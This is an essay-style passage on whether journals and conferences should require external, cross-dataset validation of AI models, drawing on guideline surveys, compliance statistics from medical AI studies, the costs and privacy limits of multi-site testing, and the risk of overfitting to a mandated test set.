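The 2026 NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track asks authors whose main contribution is a benchmark to explain what claims their dataset can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. A good explanation would help later researchers judge whether the dataset is a suitable second test for their own model.

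Wider surveys suggest that these guidelines are typical. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues searched for guidelines on medical AI up to February 2026 and found 46. They rated only 11.4% as complete, meaning that the guideline required independent outside data and also addressed the design of the study that produced the data. Most of the others covered validation only in part. The share that requires outside data may be larger than 11.4%, because a guideline could require such data and still fail on study design.

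### Whether authors comply

The cancer review by Whittle and colleagues gives the most recent evidence of practice. It covers every eligible study published in June and July 2023. These studies predate TRIPOD+AI, so they show what authors did eight years after the original TRIPOD guideline of 2015.

| Among the 89 studies with external validation | Share |
|---|---|
| Tested a model that the same study had developed | 88% |
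| Defined the outcome completely | 64% |
| Assessed calibration (whether predicted risks match actual ones) | 64% |
| Gave confidence intervals for performance | 58% |
| Defined the model's inputs completely | 46% |
| Described how they calculated predictions on the new data | 25% |
| Shared their code | 4.5% |

In 31 of the 89 studies, the test data came in groups, such as patients from different centres. None of the 31 examined whether performance differed between the groups. The researchers already had the data needed to detect a bad result at one hospital, but they published only a single overall figure.

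Nearly nine in ten of the studies tested a model that their authors had just developed. Only three of the 287 papers were purely external validations. Whittle and colleagues suspect that external validation is sometimes done as a formality rather than to find out whether a model transfers. A mandatory rule could easily make that worse, because authors who see no point in the test would have a reason to do only enough to satisfy an editor.

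Checklists don't guarantee much either. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of 118 papers that cited the earlier version of CLAIM. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist, and another 70 merely mentioned some kind of adherence. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, they found them valid for 57% to 93% of the items, with an average of 81%.

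These figures don't prove that a firmer rule would fail. TRIPOD and CLAIM have force only where a journal insists on them, but a conference can insist on a checklist too, as the NeurIPS organisers do by rejecting papers without one before review. However, they enforce only the checklist's inclusion. Checking the answers takes a reviewer's time, and whether a test set is truly separate is among the harder answers to check. It would be easier to enforce a rule that requires things an editor can see at a glance, such as a table with one row for each dataset.

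### Cost and privacy

Labels account for most of the cost of another dataset, and a team gets better value by spreading them over several places. Suppose a team can afford 2,000 labelled patients, half of them ill, and the model's AUC varies between hospitals as much as in the invented example. If all 2,000 come from one hospital, the standard error of the model's average AUC across hospitals is about 0.116. If 400 come from each of five hospitals, it is about 0.052, less than half as large. However, each extra hospital has its own contract, ethics approval and file formats, and for a small team the cost of dealing with these may exceed the cost of the labels.

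Requiring cross-dataset evaluation would be hardest on researchers who have few datasets to choose from. The Bangla hate-speech team, for instance, had to gather its own posts to get a second test. A company with contracts at fifty hospitals could meet the same rule easily. If journals applied the rule uniformly, they might publish fewer models from poorer places, where existing models most need testing.

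Hospitals often can't share medical records, but the developer can send the model to the hospital, where staff run it on their own patients' records and return only the scores. TRIPOD+AI makes this easier by calling for enough detail about the model to let others test it, or a statement of any restrictions on access. If a company refuses to release a model it sells, someone has to run it on a protected computer that neither side fully controls.

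Testing at a distance also makes mistakes harder to find. If the score is low, the developer can't look at the X-rays to see whether the hospital labelled them differently or someone accidentally rotated them all. The developer and the hospital also can't check whether their datasets share images without a method that keeps the images private. These are reasons to accept weaker evidence from private data than from public data, but private data is still worth using because a hospital's own records are often closer to real use than anything available for download.

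### When the second dataset becomes the target

If an editor named one dataset that everybody must use, authors could not pick a favourable one, and scores would be comparable between papers. But researchers would soon start developing their models with that dataset in mind.

Part of the problem is selection. If 20 versions of a model all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each is tested on 200 positive and 200 negative cases, chance gives each measured score a standard error of about 0.022. The best of the 20 would score about 0.84 on average if the errors were independent. Versions tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this kind of overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their finding is less reassuring for language models, which can memorise a published test.

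A standard dataset is also hard to drop. Kutlusan and Li kept CVC-T in their polyp study even though they found that it duplicated other images, because it is part of the usual protocol and they wanted to compare their scores with published ones. With skin images, they instead removed every test image that also appeared in the training data. Those results are cleaner, but nobody can compare them with published scores on the full test sets. If a journal prescribed a dataset by name, every author would have to choose between cleaner results and comparable scores as soon as someone found a fault in the dataset.

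Private test sets and regular replacement reduce these risks, but they need funding. Letting authors choose their datasets costs less and leaves no single test set to optimise for, but authors can then pick favourable datasets unless they have to name them in advance. In a field with many datasets, a rule could reasonably require one common dataset for comparison and another that the authors name before testing. In breast ultrasound, that would use up the only two independent collections that Kutlusan and Li could find.
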